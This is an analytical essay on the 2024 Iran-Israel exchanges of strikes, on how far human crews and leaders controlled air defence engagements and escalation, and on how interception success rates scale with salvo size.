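Iran's choice of targets fits this claim fairly well. According to JINSA, most experts think Iran aimed mainly at the Nevatim and Ramon air bases in the southern desert and an intelligence post on Mount Hermon in the Golan Heights. Iran said the jets that bombed Damascus had flown from Nevatim and the Hermon post had supplied intelligence. RUSI's *Pulling Punches* adds that Iran did not bring in Hezbollah's vast arsenal, which was much closer to Israel and could have made the defence far harder. It concludes that Iran wanted a spectacular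 attack that did minimal damage.

The slow drones are weaker evidence of restraint than they first appear. CSIS notes that images of them spread on social media hours before they arrived. Azimi takes their use as a sign that Iran had calculated the attack and perhaps even coordinated it with Washington. But an attacker who wants drones and ballistic missiles to arrive together has to launch the drones hours earlier, which gives warning whether or not the attacker intends it.

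### The force behind the April attack

Iran chose a narrow set of targets but fired heavily at them. JINSA reports that Israel estimated the warheads carried more than 60 tons of explosives. *Inside the White House's Frenetic Scramble*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, says Washington thought American and Israeli forces could handle 50 ballistic missiles but was unsure about more than 100. If Iran's planners made a similar estimate, they expected dozens of warheads to land.

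The American official on the press call said Iran clearly intended "to destroy and to cause casualties" but had not succeeded. Kirby, speaking for the White House, called the idea of a planned failure "categorically false". He said Iran fired so many weapons because it knew the defences would stop a large share and wanted as many as possible to get through.

The scale of the attack also surprised American and Israeli officials. JNS's *'NYT': Israel underestimated Iranian counterattack* relays a New York Times report that they first expected a fairly limited response, then had to revise their estimate "again and again". One American who took part in the defence told Stein, in *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, that intelligence had not expected 120 ballistic missiles, although the forces had prepared for that many. This surprise counts against the idea, implied by some reports about back channels,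 that the two sides had quietly agreed on the size of the attack, though it can't alone establish that Iran wanted to kill people.

About half of Iran's ballistic missiles reportedly failed at launch or in flight, which Iranian commanders have explained in a way that suggests restraint. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Guards' missile force, said that Iran had held back its best missiles. MP-IDSA cites his later claim that Iran used only 20 percent of what it had prepared. Shaikh of CSIS doubts that Iran withheld missiles such as the Khorramshahr to avoid escalation. MP-IDSA thinks Iran meant the attack as a demonstration, but describes the Kheibar Shekan, which Iran did fire, as new and advanced.

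Some evidence also suggests that the failures worried Tehran. Kahana (2024), in *Half of missiles fired during Iran's attack on Israel failed en route*, quotes a Western security source who said Iran held test launches in August because so many missiles had failed in April. If Iran had wanted its missiles to fail, it would have had no reason to test them. But this evidence comes from one unnamed source, speaking to an Israeli newspaper.

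In the April attack, Iran probably limited where it aimed and how long it meant to fight, but not the force it used against its chosen targets. This reading is close to Carter and Kagan's view that Iran wanted to cause significant damage without provoking a massive reply, and it fits Azimi's account from Tehran. It also makes the American and Iranian statements easier to reconcile. Iran may well have hoped to wreck aircraft and kill people at Nevatim while sparing Israel's cities.

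### What Al-Asad showed about reading intent from damage

In January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed General Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' foreign operations. Iran retaliated by firing about 15 short-range ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, chiefly Al-Asad. It warned the Iraqi government first, and the warning allowed the Americans to take cover. President Donald Trump announced the next morning that no Americans had been harmed, and he ordered no military reply. Early reports concluded that Iran had aimed to miss.

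The more than 100 brain injuries came to light over the following weeks. Blast waves can injure the brain without leaving a visible wound. CSIS notes that 80 soldiers received the Purple Heart, the American medal for troops wounded by an enemy. The first reports had therefore been wrong about the damage, and people had used them to infer what Iran wanted.

The second part of the error would have remained even with better casualty figures. Nobody died at Al-Asad, but large warheads exploded on an occupied base, and a slightly different pattern of impacts or a slower move to the shelters could have killed many people. The advance warning reduced the number of people in the open, but it didn't make the attack harmless, and Iran still chose to hit the base. Commentators made the same mistake about the April 2024 attack when they cited Iran's warnings and the low toll as proof that it was symbolic.

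Al-Asad also matters for understanding how exchanges stop. Trump decided against a reply while he believed the attack had hurt nobody. The brain injuries became known slowly, after the moment for retaliation had passed. Iran's attack seemed limited partly because the Americans did not yet know what harm it had done.

### Israel's reply near Isfahan

At 9 p.m. in Washington on 13 April (4 a.m. in Israel), President Joe Biden called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. "You got a win. Take the win," he said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), and added that the United States would neither join nor support a counterattack. The two leaders knew by then that the defence had largely worked, though not yet how well. The official on the White House call described Biden as trying to "slow things down" when emotions were high.

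Some Israeli ministers wanted to strike at once. The Christian Science Monitor's *In words and deeds, US seeks Israeli restraint after Iran's attack* cites Israeli press reports that the war cabinet put off these demands on Sunday, met again on Monday and planned another meeting for Tuesday. Ynet's *Israel restrained extensive strike on Iran to avoid war, report says*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, describes Biden's phone call as the turning point. Biden argued that Israel had no reason to escalate because it and its partners had intercepted most of the attack. Israel then planned a limited strike for Monday night but postponed it at the last minute.

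Israel had considered a much bigger attack. Senior Israeli officials told the Times reporter Ronen Bergman that leaders first discussed bombarding several military targets across Iran, but gave this up under pressure from the United States and other allies. The Spokesman-Review reports that they came close to ordering a more extensive attack. Netanyahu meanwhile assured ministers from his own party that the response would be "sensible".

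This is the best evidence in the April exchange for the control reading's claim that a successful defence gives leaders room to wait. Shaikh had only inferred the link between light damage and a small reply. Bergman's sources and the Times account show a president using the light damage as an argument with a cabinet that was considering a larger plan. An American defence official made the same point the day after the attack, saying that missile defence had created "space and flexibility for decisions on next steps". All these people had an interest in seeming wise afterwards, so their accounts may make the process seem more orderly than it was.

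Israel struck early on 19 April, and Washington got a few minutes' notice. Missiles hit the S-300 radar near Isfahan, and according to Bergman, Israel also used small attack drones to confuse Iranian air defences. This helps to explain how Iranian officials could mention only drones. CSIS's *Assessing Israel's Strike on Iran* describes the strike as a difficult balance between escalation and inaction, in which Israel destroyed very little but showed that it could reach the area of Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment site. An American official quoted by Crisis Group also said that Israel "was not looking to escalate".

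The strike was small but not trivial. The Iran Primer's *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran* cites satellite images of a damaged S-300 radar at the Eighth Shekari Air Base. ABC News' *Satellite photos suggest Iran air defense radar struck in Isfahan* describes the loss of that one radar as far more damage than Iran's entire salvo had done to Israel.

Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, had warned two days earlier that even the "tiniest attack" would bring a massive and harsh response. Iran then behaved as if Israel had not attacked it. Amir-Abdollahian told NBC News that the drones were "more like toys that our children play with" and that nobody had proved a connection with Israel (Ward and al-Mughrabi, 2024). Officials blamed "infiltrators", so Iran did not have to strike Israel in response. Israel made this easier by not claiming responsibility, and MP-IDSA seems right to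 call the ambiguity an off-ramp.

Iran's leaders probably knew what had happened. Two Iranian officials told The New York Times that Israel had struck an S-300 system, so at least part of the government knew. Iran understood the attack as limited and publicly treated it as even smaller. Its leaders made a political decision to overlook a hit that any military damage assessment would have recorded, and not to carry out a threat the president had just made. This worked because both governments were willing to leave the facts vague.

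### If one missile had hit an apartment block

If one of the missiles Iran aimed at an air base in April had gone astray and killed dozens of people in an apartment block, Iran's orders, targets and messages would still have been the same.

A risk of accident that looks negligible for one missile adds up over a large salvo. JINSA notes that Iran fired hundreds of weapons, some of limited accuracy, from a great distance at a small and densely populated country, and estimates that 55 to 65 of the ballistic missiles did not fail in flight. If each of 60 missiles had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the interceptors and hitting an occupied building, the probability of at least one such hit would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6 percent. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be about 45 percent. These per-missile chances are invented, since nobody has published a real estimate.

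Biden could not have told Netanyahu to "take the win," because his whole case for restraint was that the attack had failed, and Israelis would have seen pictures of the building before the phone call. The Americans learned of the injuries at Al-Asad after they had decided to stop, but the Israeli cabinet would have known about the deaths before it decided anything. It already had a plan to bomb several military targets across Iran, and the ministers who wanted to strike immediately would have had a much stronger argument. Israel would most likely have carried out something like that larger plan.

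That would have made Iran's next decision harder too. Iranian officials could dismiss a few drones and a damaged radar as the work of infiltrators with toys, but they could hardly have said the same of Israeli bombing across the country. Iran had publicly promised that its second response would be considerably more severe, and it would have had to either carry out the threat or visibly abandon it. The White House had similar concerns before the attack. The official on the press call said that success for Iran could have caused "an uncontrollable escalation" across the region.

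Several things might still have stopped the sequence. Crisis Group's *The Israel-Iran Crisis* (2024) lists Israel's reasons for caution that April: an overstretched army in Gaza, a limited war with Hezbollah, a strained economy and a need to keep the partners who had just defended it. All of these would still have applied. Iran could have used the Swiss channel to say that it had not aimed at the building, and its message that it had finished was already on its way. A regional war was not certain, and it is quite possible that a large Israeli reply would have been followed by another pause.

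Even in the worst case, the conflict would have escalated over hours and days, through cabinet meetings and phone calls. How well the interceptors and missiles worked would have affected the decisions, but people would have ordered each new strike. The resulting war would therefore not have been a flash war, even though neither government had planned it in April.

What could have happened matters most for the claim that Iran's attack was limited in aim, because the same orders could have led to a cratered runway or a massacre. RUSI thinks that Iran meant to do minimal damage, but still calls the government "deeply reckless" for risking a hit on a crowded urban area. Crisis Group credited the outcome to calculation, preparation and "a degree of luck". To the extent that the limit depended on luck, it was weaker, even if Iran sincerely meant to keep to it.

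### What changed in October

Iranian commanders were less inclined to hold back in October than they had been in April. They fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles and left out the drones and cruise missiles, which had given the longest warning and done the least damage in the April attack. Janes, a British defence publisher, notes that fighter aircraft had found those relatively easy to shoot down. JINSA considers the October attack smaller and simpler than April's but in many ways more dangerous, partly because Iran used its most advanced missiles.

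Iran also gave much less warning. It had threatened revenge since the killing of Haniyeh at the end of July, so the attack was not unexpected, and the United States had again sent ships and aircraft to the region. But there was nothing comparable to the twelve days of specific public threats and messages to neighbours before the April attack. The United States announced only a few hours before the missiles arrived that an attack was imminent.

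The targets changed as well. An American official said in the White House's *Background Press Call on Israel's Targeted Strikes Against Military Targets in Iran* (2024) that many of the missiles had targeted Tel Aviv and could have killed hundreds of civilians. Iran said it had aimed at air bases and at the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The headquarters is just north of Tel Aviv, so the two descriptions may partly refer to the same missiles. Even on Iran's version, firing ballistic missiles at a building on the edge of Israel's largest urban area is very different from firing them at a desert air base, because a small error could have produced the apartment-block disaster.

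The design of the October attack doesn't show that Iran had given up on limits and now wanted mass casualties. Iran sent more and better ballistic missiles than in April, with less notice. We would expect this from a government that wanted more damage, but also from one that still wanted only a few visible hits on military sites. Iranian planners had learned in April that most of what they launched would fail or be intercepted, so even the limited damage they had failed to do then would take a stronger attack.

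Iran was clearly willing to accept more risk than before. It still observed some limits. It attacked on one night, named military and intelligence targets, and announced afterwards that its action was over unless Israel retaliated. The effect was again small, with one person killed, a Palestinian in the West Bank. But Washington did not see the attack as limited. The White House called it a significant escalation and promised serious consequences, and this time Biden did not ask Israel to refrain from retaliating.

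### Israel's reply of 26 October

In October, the United States pressed Israel over which targets to strike. Biden said publicly on 2 October that he would not support an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear sites, and two days later he suggested that Israel consider alternatives to hitting oil fields. Iran might have fought a long war to protect its nuclear programme, while an attack on oil could have raised prices worldwide and led Iran to strike the Gulf states' oil industries.

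In return, Washington could offer Israel protection and ways to punish Iran without bombing it. The White House official listed new sanctions on Iran's oil sector and the tankers carrying its illicit exports, European sanctions on Iranian airlines, and British and Australian sanctions on the missile programme. The United States also sent the THAAD battery to Israel and worked to strengthen Israel's air defences in the days before the strike. This help protected Israel against Iranian retaliation and presumably gave American advice more weight. In a phone call the week before, Biden encouraged Netanyahu to design a response that would deter further attacks while lowering the risk of escalation.

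The strike that followed was far larger than the one near Isfahan, but it stayed within the limits Biden had set. Israel hit air defences and factories that made missiles and drones, but not the oil industry or the main nuclear plants. The White House described the targets as military and outside populated areas. The restraint looks deliberate, since Israel's aircraft attacked in several waves and could have hit more valuable targets once they had weakened the defences. American pressure and Israel's own caution both favoured restraint, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

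Press reports said that Israel had also used intermediaries to tell Iran beforehand which kinds of target it would hit and which it would spare, but Netanyahu's office denied this. The American messages to Iran are better documented. The White House official said that the United States had used direct and indirect channels to tell Iran that the direct exchange should end there. Israel, which had not claimed its April strike, now announced that its response was complete, much as Iran had done in public after its own April attack.

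Iranian officials described the damage as limited, and Iran threatened to respond but did not attack Israel again before June 2025. This suggests that Iran saw the strike as one it could absorb. Casualties were few, but Israel had destroyed S-300 batteries that protected important sites and damaged the industry that Iran needed to replace the missiles it had fired. These losses made Iran easier to attack the next time.

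## What the air defences decided and what people decided

The crews who shot down Iran's missiles in 2024 had seconds for each decision, and many of them were in their early twenties. The control reading holds only if these crews did more than approve whatever the software proposed, because approval alone would not have given them control of Israel's defence.

### One missile, step by step

A ballistic missile from Iran needs about 12 minutes to reach Israel, and Ohana (2025), in *The IDF Soldiers Operating the Arrow Air Defense System*, allows only 10. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, describe in general terms what such a system does in that time. Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defence organisation, has supplied many of the Israeli details in two talks in Washington. Together these accounts give eight steps:

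1. Launch detection. Sensors and software do most of this. Israel's Green Pine radars provide long-range detection, and Patel called the information that the United States shares in real time essential. A detection and sensor management officer, a role that one lieutenant described to Israel National News, oversees the sensors. The number of seconds between a launch in Iran and the first alert in Israel is not public.
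2. Tracking. Software turns the radar signals into a track, estimates what kind of object it is and shares the track with the other Israeli systems. It keeps updating the track for as long as the missile flies, while the crew watches for mistakes. The rules for classifying objects are secret, and so is the error rate.
3. Predicted impact point. Software calculates this within seconds, because a missile that only coasts follows a predictable curve. If the curve ends in the sea or empty desert, the system recommends holding fire. Missiles that can steer are harder to predict. People decide in advance which areas to protect, but the full list is not public.
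4. Choice of interceptor. Software makes most of these choices under a policy that the Israeli Air Force sets, according to All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026). The policy takes account of stocks and of which batteries are active. Neither its wording nor the time the calculation takes is public.
5. Approval. An interception officer accepts the recommendation, rejects it or changes it. Ohana reports that an Arrow 3 launch requires a decision within seconds. The exact limit for each system is secret.
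6. Launch. The officer presses a button, and machines do the rest almost at once. In the American Patriot system, the control station selects a launcher and sends data to the interceptor. Arrow's version of this step is not public.
7. Guidance. Radar and the interceptor's own electronics steer it to the target, which takes minutes for an Arrow 3. Crews do not describe steering it themselves, and it is unclear whether they can call it off in flight.
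8. Assessment. If the interceptor hits, the target disappears from the screen. If it misses, there may be time for another shot. Patel said that Israel developed Arrow 3 partly for this reason, since an interception high above the atmosphere lets the defence shoot, look and shoot again. He did not say whether software or an officer orders the second shot.

The missile flies for ten minutes or more, but the officer has only seconds to decide because the other steps take up most of that time. Radar has to track the missile long enough to predict its path, and the interceptor needs time to climb and meet it far from Israel.

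Crews have less time to deal with each missile when many are fired together. Patel described the April 2024 attack as lasting 20 minutes. If the 60 or so ballistic missiles that did not fail in flight had been spread evenly over that period, one would have arrived every 20 seconds, and they probably came closer together. Several crews shared the work, but they could not have compared every missile with every available interceptor by hand, so software had to make those comparisons before an officer could make a useful choice.

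People therefore control the choice of interceptor mostly in advance, by writing the policy that the software applies. This can be real control, like a general's standing orders to soldiers. But nobody considers the individual missile unless an officer steps in, and the choice can cost lives. Early in the 2026 war, a ballistic missile killed nine people in the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh. Officials told Ynet (2026) that the air force had not used Arrow against it, although Arrow would have had a significantly better chance of stopping it than the interceptors it fired. Later in March, David's Sling interceptors missed the missiles that hit Arad and Dimona, and officials stressed that the system itself chooses which interceptor to use. If software chose the weaker interceptor in these cases, the last chance to correct the choice was for an officer to overrule it.

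### The officers who press the button

The best evidence that officers do change the software's recommendations comes from Patel's July 2024 talk at CSIS. The host asked whether spoken coordination with allies would have been harder if more of the weapons in the April attack had been fast. Patel agreed, and said this was why the software makes a recommendation that operators can approve or change. He said they had intervened and changed it "in a lot of cases", and that this had made the defence more successful.

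Patel was discussing the April attack, but he did not explicitly say the remark was about that night, and he gave no count or example. An earlier talk, published as CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* (2023), suggests what the changes may have been. He said the software might rate Iron Dome as sufficient while the operator decides to fire a David's Sling interceptor as well, to make sure. An operator can also order a shot with only a 50 percent chance of success, or refuse one that the software rates as certain to hit. Iron Dome's designers had thought an operator would have no time to intervene, but the system now allows it.

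It is unclear from these accounts how much depended on operators' approval. Patel said operators approve what needs approval and intervene where necessary, which could describe both a human in the loop and a human on the loop. He had said in 2023 that Israel's systems coordinate with one another automatically unless an operator intervenes. Bode and Watts note that Arrow can run in automatic mode in certain circumstances. Israel has not disclosed whether its crews used that mode during the Iranian attacks.

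Officers who have fired interceptors describe making the decision themselves. In 2017, Ynet's *Trigger fingers* interviewed three of them, each responsible for a different system:

- Chen Shaked, barely 20, had been at his Arrow battery for a month and a half when a missile from Syria appeared on his screen at night, without any intelligence warning. He called in his team, which was ready 14 seconds later, and decided to fire. He said the missile could have hit before he had taken the question to his superiors.
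- Dima Kisilov, 23, commanded an Iron Dome crew when four rockets flew towards the resort of Eilat. He had 15 seconds at most and used 14 of them. He had just enough time to ask his technician what he was seeing, because their screens showed slightly different data.
- Ron Shavit commanded a Patriot crew in 2014, when a drone approached from Gaza. He radioed the commander of the air force, who gave permission to fire. Shavit said such a decision takes between 10 and 45 seconds.

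Shavit was able to consult the top of the air force, probably because the drone flew more slowly than a rocket or ballistic missile. For the faster weapons, a junior officer made the decision alone but under standing orders. Kisilov insisted that his system had no autopilot. The display showed birds and clouds as well as rockets, and he had to work out whether the rockets threatened Israel or were part of the fighting inside Egypt's Sinai Peninsula.

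Officers don't always get advance warning. In *There is a great deal of tension when the interceptor is launched*, an article from IAI, the Israeli company that makes Arrow, a major describes intercepting a missile from Yemen in October 2023. Nobody had called to tell him it was coming.

Israel had days of warning before the April 2024 attack, and Shaked's solitary decision is a poor guide to that night. Lieutenant Colonel Eyal Frankel, who commanded the Arrow battalion, told Ohana that dozens of people, including senior commanders, filled the interception centre. He thought outsiders underestimated how much the system depended on human input. Even so, Ohana reports that one person ultimately decides when, where and how to fire Arrow. In CTech's *Star Wars became reality*, a former head of the Arrow programme says that nobody had previously had to intercept such a dense barrage of long-range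 ballistic missiles.

During the June 2025 war, an Iron Dome crew described in Ynet's *Failures happen, you can't stop* usually worked shifts of about three and a half hours, with five soldiers in a control trailer: a commander, a technician and the soldiers who handled interceptions. In an account carried by The Jerusalem Post (2025), a lieutenant said that headquarters staff, technical experts and air defence soldiers at the Arrow centre worked together on every launch towards Israel.

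All these witnesses are Israeli officers or officials, and most spoke with the military's approval. They had reason to emphasise skill and judgement. Their accounts establish that people held the authority to fire, but not how often an officer doubted a recommendation and was right to change it.

### Checking drones against a road map

The American pilots who fought Iran's drones in April 2024 had more time to look at their targets. Stein interviewed US Air Force personnel in October 2025 and published their account in November. Planners divided the likely routes into three corridors and put four fighters in each. By Stein's figures for each type of jet, the twelve jets carried 88 air-to-air missiles, and there were more than 200 targets.

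The main problem was telling drones from cars. A Shahed flies very low and about as fast as a car on an open road, so the two can look alike on radar. A pilot might start with 20 objects on the screen. Before beginning the firing process, the pilot checked a moving map for a nearby road, then used an infrared camera to look for headlights or other signs of a vehicle.

Pilots could make these checks because the drones were slow. A pilot could let some pass, turn round, catch up and start identifying them again. The desert also made identification easier because it had few roads and people. Stein expects the same job to be much harder over Europe.

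The pilots still worked under great pressure. The first jets fired all their missiles within 20 minutes and passed their data to the aircraft replacing them. The flash from each launch briefly blinded pilots wearing night-vision goggles, so they had to fly low over the desert by their instruments. Debris from ballistic missiles that others had intercepted fell through the corridors they used to return to base, and some pilots had to swerve to avoid it.

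The pilots decided whether an object was a weapon at all, while the human control in Patel's examples concerns how to engage an object that the system has already identified as a threat. An operator can be good at choosing how to engage a threat without having enough time to check what an object is, and mistakes about identity are the ones that kill airline passengers and friendly pilots.

### How closely the Israelis and Americans worked together

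Patel's account of Israeli and American cooperation in April 2024 differs from that of Stein's interviewees. Patel said that the two forces saw the same picture of the sky and that their coordination was fully integrated. They exchanged data and spoke to each other, so one side could ask for help with a threat or tell the other not to fire because it would handle the missile itself. Stein's interviewees said that the United States had planned its defence independently of Israel, that the two coordinated only enough to keep aircraft apart, and that the Israeli Air Force didn't let its pilots use the coalition's radio frequency.

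Patel and Stein may partly be describing different jobs. Patel runs ground-based missile defence, where Israeli and American systems have exchanged data for years through Link 16, a military data network. Stein mainly asked air force personnel about fighting drones from the air. They also had different reasons for what they emphasised. Patel was thanking an American audience for decades of funding, while Stein was arguing that Western forces need to share data better.

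The disagreement remains, however, because Stein also writes that different branches of the US military worked independently against the ballistic missiles, used different terms and units, and had no way to share data. He thinks this increased the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. If he is right, "fully integrated" overstates the coordination even for missile defence, although Israel's own batteries may have been closely linked.

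Cooperation seems to have become closer by the 2026 war. In *Hitting a rock with a rock* (Burridge, 2026), an Israeli reservist describes American and Israeli personnel sitting side by side in an operations room and coordinating in real time. This matters for human control because an officer needs to know what other forces are doing before overruling the software. Without that information, the officer may waste an extra interceptor on a missile that another force is about to destroy, or hold fire and let one through.

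### Can an operator's control be nominal?

Bode and Watts argue that people who operate air defences can have formal authority over each shot and still have little real control. They think real control requires operators to understand how the system reaches its decisions and what its known weaknesses are. Operators must also know what is happening around them and be able to question the system's recommendations instead of simply trusting them. They find that modern air defences often prevent operators from doing any of this.

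Lack of time is the simplest reason a human veto may have little effect. Several short-range systems in the catalogue take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing in automatic mode. That leaves operators little time to deliberate, so those with a right of veto may only be able to watch the weapon fire.

Automation also changes the operators' work from tracking and aiming to mostly monitoring a machine, which leaves them with too little to do for hours and too much in a crisis. They lose practice and find it harder to notice when something is wrong. The system may also be too complex for them to question. The Patriot's battle management software has more than 3.5 million lines of code, and its operators cannot examine the reasons for a classification while an apparent missile is approaching.

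Training can make this worse by teaching crews to trust the machine. The main example is the Patriot system in the 2003 Iraq campaign, where two of its 11 engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. The crew that shot down a British Tornado had about one minute to decide, and the officer in charge was a 22-year-old who had just finished training. The software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. Its criteria for recognising these missiles covered models from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The US Army knew that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it had reduced crews' training and experience because it trusted the automatic mode.

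John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, says the legal requirement for a human decision can amount to having a "warm body" at the controls. Bode and Watts don't think anyone planned this. Militaries added automation through a series of software updates that each seemed reasonable, and operators ended up with a small role that was very hard to perform well.

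Patel's account is a serious reply to the concern that operators merely approve the system's recommendations. Operators who often change those recommendations must understand the system well enough to have a view of their own. Israeli crews also had advantages that the Patriot crews lacked. Before the April attack, each shift trained for different scenarios. The day after the attack, Patel briefed American colleagues and compared it with an exercise from a few weeks earlier because the two had been so similar.

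Bode and Watts's method also favours their conclusion. Their detailed cases are all accidents, which show how human control fails but not how often it works, because when an operator stops a mistaken shot there is no accident to investigate. Their catalogue covers more than accidents, but it describes what the systems can do and contains little about how crews use them.

However, Patel's reply is weaker on whether officers check the software's identification of targets. In his examples, they fire an additional interceptor or choose whether to take a difficult shot. An officer can make such choices well and still accept the software's classification of the object as a missile. Israel has not published records that would show whether operators also rejected false targets, or whether their changes improved the result.

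Israeli operators probably had real influence over how the defence used its interceptors in April 2024, when they were well prepared and had days of warning. Their control over what counted as a threat is much less certain. This may matter less for ballistic missiles, which are hard to confuse with airliners because they climb into space and fall at several times the speed of sound. But software can generate a track for a missile that does not exist, as the Patriot's did in 2003.

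Requiring approval from higher up can make air defences too slow. After the 2003 accidents, the US Army made Patriot crews get specific permission from the air force before firing. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of use, because ballistic missiles would arrive before permission did.

### Flight 752 and the limits of a person in the loop

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American troops at Al-Asad, and its defences were on their highest alert in case the United States retaliated.

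The crew operated a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system mounted on a vehicle. According to Bode and Watts, the crew did not have a full picture of the air traffic around Tehran and had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. When the airliner appeared on their radar, they mistook it for a cruise missile. They tried to contact their superiors for permission to fire, but either jamming or heavy network traffic prevented them from getting through. They had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw, and they fired two missiles.

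Iran at first denied responsibility, and the head of its civil aviation organisation called a missile strike scientifically impossible. Three days after the crash, General Hajizadeh, the missile force commander who later said that Iran had held back in April 2024, admitted that the aircraft had been flying normally and that Iran had made the mistake.

The Tor can fire automatically, and Bode and Watts are not certain which mode it was in. But they think a person probably made the decision to fire, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them. The aircraft's speed, height and position in a civilian corridor should also have warned the crew. If they are right, a human in the loop made an error that an algorithm would probably have avoided.

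The crew lacked almost everything that Bode and Watts consider necessary for real control. It had only seconds to decide, no wider radar picture and no one to consult, and it had been primed to expect an attack. Human error is an accurate but incomplete explanation, because somebody had put a frightened crew in that position while civilian flights were still taking off.

A well-equipped crew with several minutes to decide can also be wrong. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the captain received reports that it was descending towards the ship. The computer had contributed to the confusion by changing the aircraft's track number and giving the old number to an American jet landing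 elsewhere. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. A nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

The Vincennes case makes the value of Patel's overrides harder to judge. Both crews were wrong, although the Vincennes crew departed from what its machine showed and the Patriot crew accepted what its machine showed. Operators need to know when to trust the software, and counting how often they overrule it cannot measure that skill.

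### Three American jets over Kuwait

Misidentifications continued in the 2026 war. On 1 March, its second day, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (Al-Monitor, 2026). Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and the cause was still under investigation at the time.

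It is not clear that automation had anything to do with the shootdown. In June, Iranian state television interviewed three pilots who said they had flown two old F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American base. They said that their intrusion caused the confusion and that a Kuwaiti fighter jet, rather than a ground battery, had shot down the Americans. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) presents this as the pilots' claim. They hid their faces and had an obvious reason to take credit, so their account is weak evidence. If it is true, a pilot made the error, and the case offers little evidence about automated air defence.

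Either version supports Stein's warning about forces that operate in the same crowded airspace without fully sharing information. In *US F-15 Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait, All Pilots Safe* (2026), Marty France, a retired US Air Force general, calls coordination with allies difficult and finds the loss of three aircraft troubling. A moment's confusion might explain the loss of one jet, but losing three suggests that the mistaken identification lasted through several shots, or that nobody could correct it in time.

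The incident suggests that two years of experience with Iranian attacks had not solved the problem of identifying friendly forces. It does not show that Israeli crews lacked control in April 2024, because they had different equipment and preparation, and their hardest task was to stop ballistic missiles.

### Control of an engagement and control of escalation

People control an engagement by deciding whether a particular weapon fires at a particular target, and leaders control escalation by deciding whether, when and how hard to attack another country. In April 2024, an officer at an Arrow console had seconds to decide whether to fire, while the Israeli cabinet had days to decide whether and how to respond to Iran.

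People can lose control over individual engagements and keep control over escalation, or the reverse. The crew that destroyed flight 752 made a terrible engagement decision, yet Washington and Tehran let their exchange of strikes end there. Good decisions by air defence crews cannot prevent a government from choosing a larger war. Israel's defences worked well in April 2024, and fourteen months later its government launched a far bigger campaign against Iran.

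Patel's testimony is therefore only indirect evidence that people controlled the escalation. Even if software had fired every interceptor in April without approval, the cabinet would still have had to decide how to respond to Iran. Knowing whether people approved the interceptions is not enough to establish whether they controlled the escalation.

Interception decisions and ministers' decisions are still connected. If an officer adds an interceptor, or the software selects a weaker one, that can change how much damage ministers have to answer for, even if neither choice takes the next round of the conflict into account.

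Political decisions also change how crews behave. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the ship's captain had decided not to fire on the aircraft. The United States then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to shoot first, and the Vincennes was operating under those looser rules when it destroyed flight 655. In January 2020 Iran's leaders chose to attack American troops and put their air defences on alert for a reply. None came, but the crew near Tehran was expecting one when the airliner took off.

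## How well the defences held as the salvos grew

Published success rates for the defence of Israel run from 35 to 99 percent. The defences did better in some attacks than in others, but most of the spread comes from differences in how successes were counted. The control reading depends on these numbers, because a cabinet can safely wait only if few missiles got through and it knows that enough interceptors remain for the next attack.

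### What a second and a third shot add

Suppose one interceptor destroys its target with probability p. If a battery fires n interceptors at the same missile and their outcomes are independent, they all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of stopping the missile is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 100 incoming missiles, with p = 0.8. Leakage is the share of incoming weapons that get through.

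| Shots at each missile | Chance of stopping it | Expected leakage | Interceptors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20 of 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 96% | 4 of 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 99.2% | about 1 of 100 | 300 |

The second hundred interceptors stop 16 more missiles, and the third hundred only about three. On the same assumptions, the shoot-look-shoot method that Patel described also lets four missiles through, but it uses 120 interceptors instead of 200, because only the 20 missiles missed by the first shot need a second. Payne (2025), in *The Twelve-Day War*, suggests that Israel's several layers of defence may have allowed such second shots in June 2025.

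One fault can make several interceptors miss, so real shots are not fully independent. The radar may follow debris instead of the warhead, or all the interceptors may share a design flaw. Suppose that 10 out of 100 missiles are therefore impossible to hit, and that each interceptor has an 89 percent chance against the rest. One shot at each missile still stops 80 of them, but a second shot reduces the number that get through only from 20 to 11, and a third only to 10.

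Saturation also limits a defence. Suppose it has 200 interceptors ready to fire, no time to reload and again p = 0.8. Against 100 missiles it can fire two at each, and four get through. Against 200 it can fire one at each, and 40 get through. Against 300, 100 missiles meet no interceptor and 40 of the rest get through, for a total of 140. In this invented example, tripling the salvo increases the number of hits 35-fold, which is why the size of a single salvo can matter more than the number of missiles fired over a whole war.

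### What the 99 percent counted in April 2024

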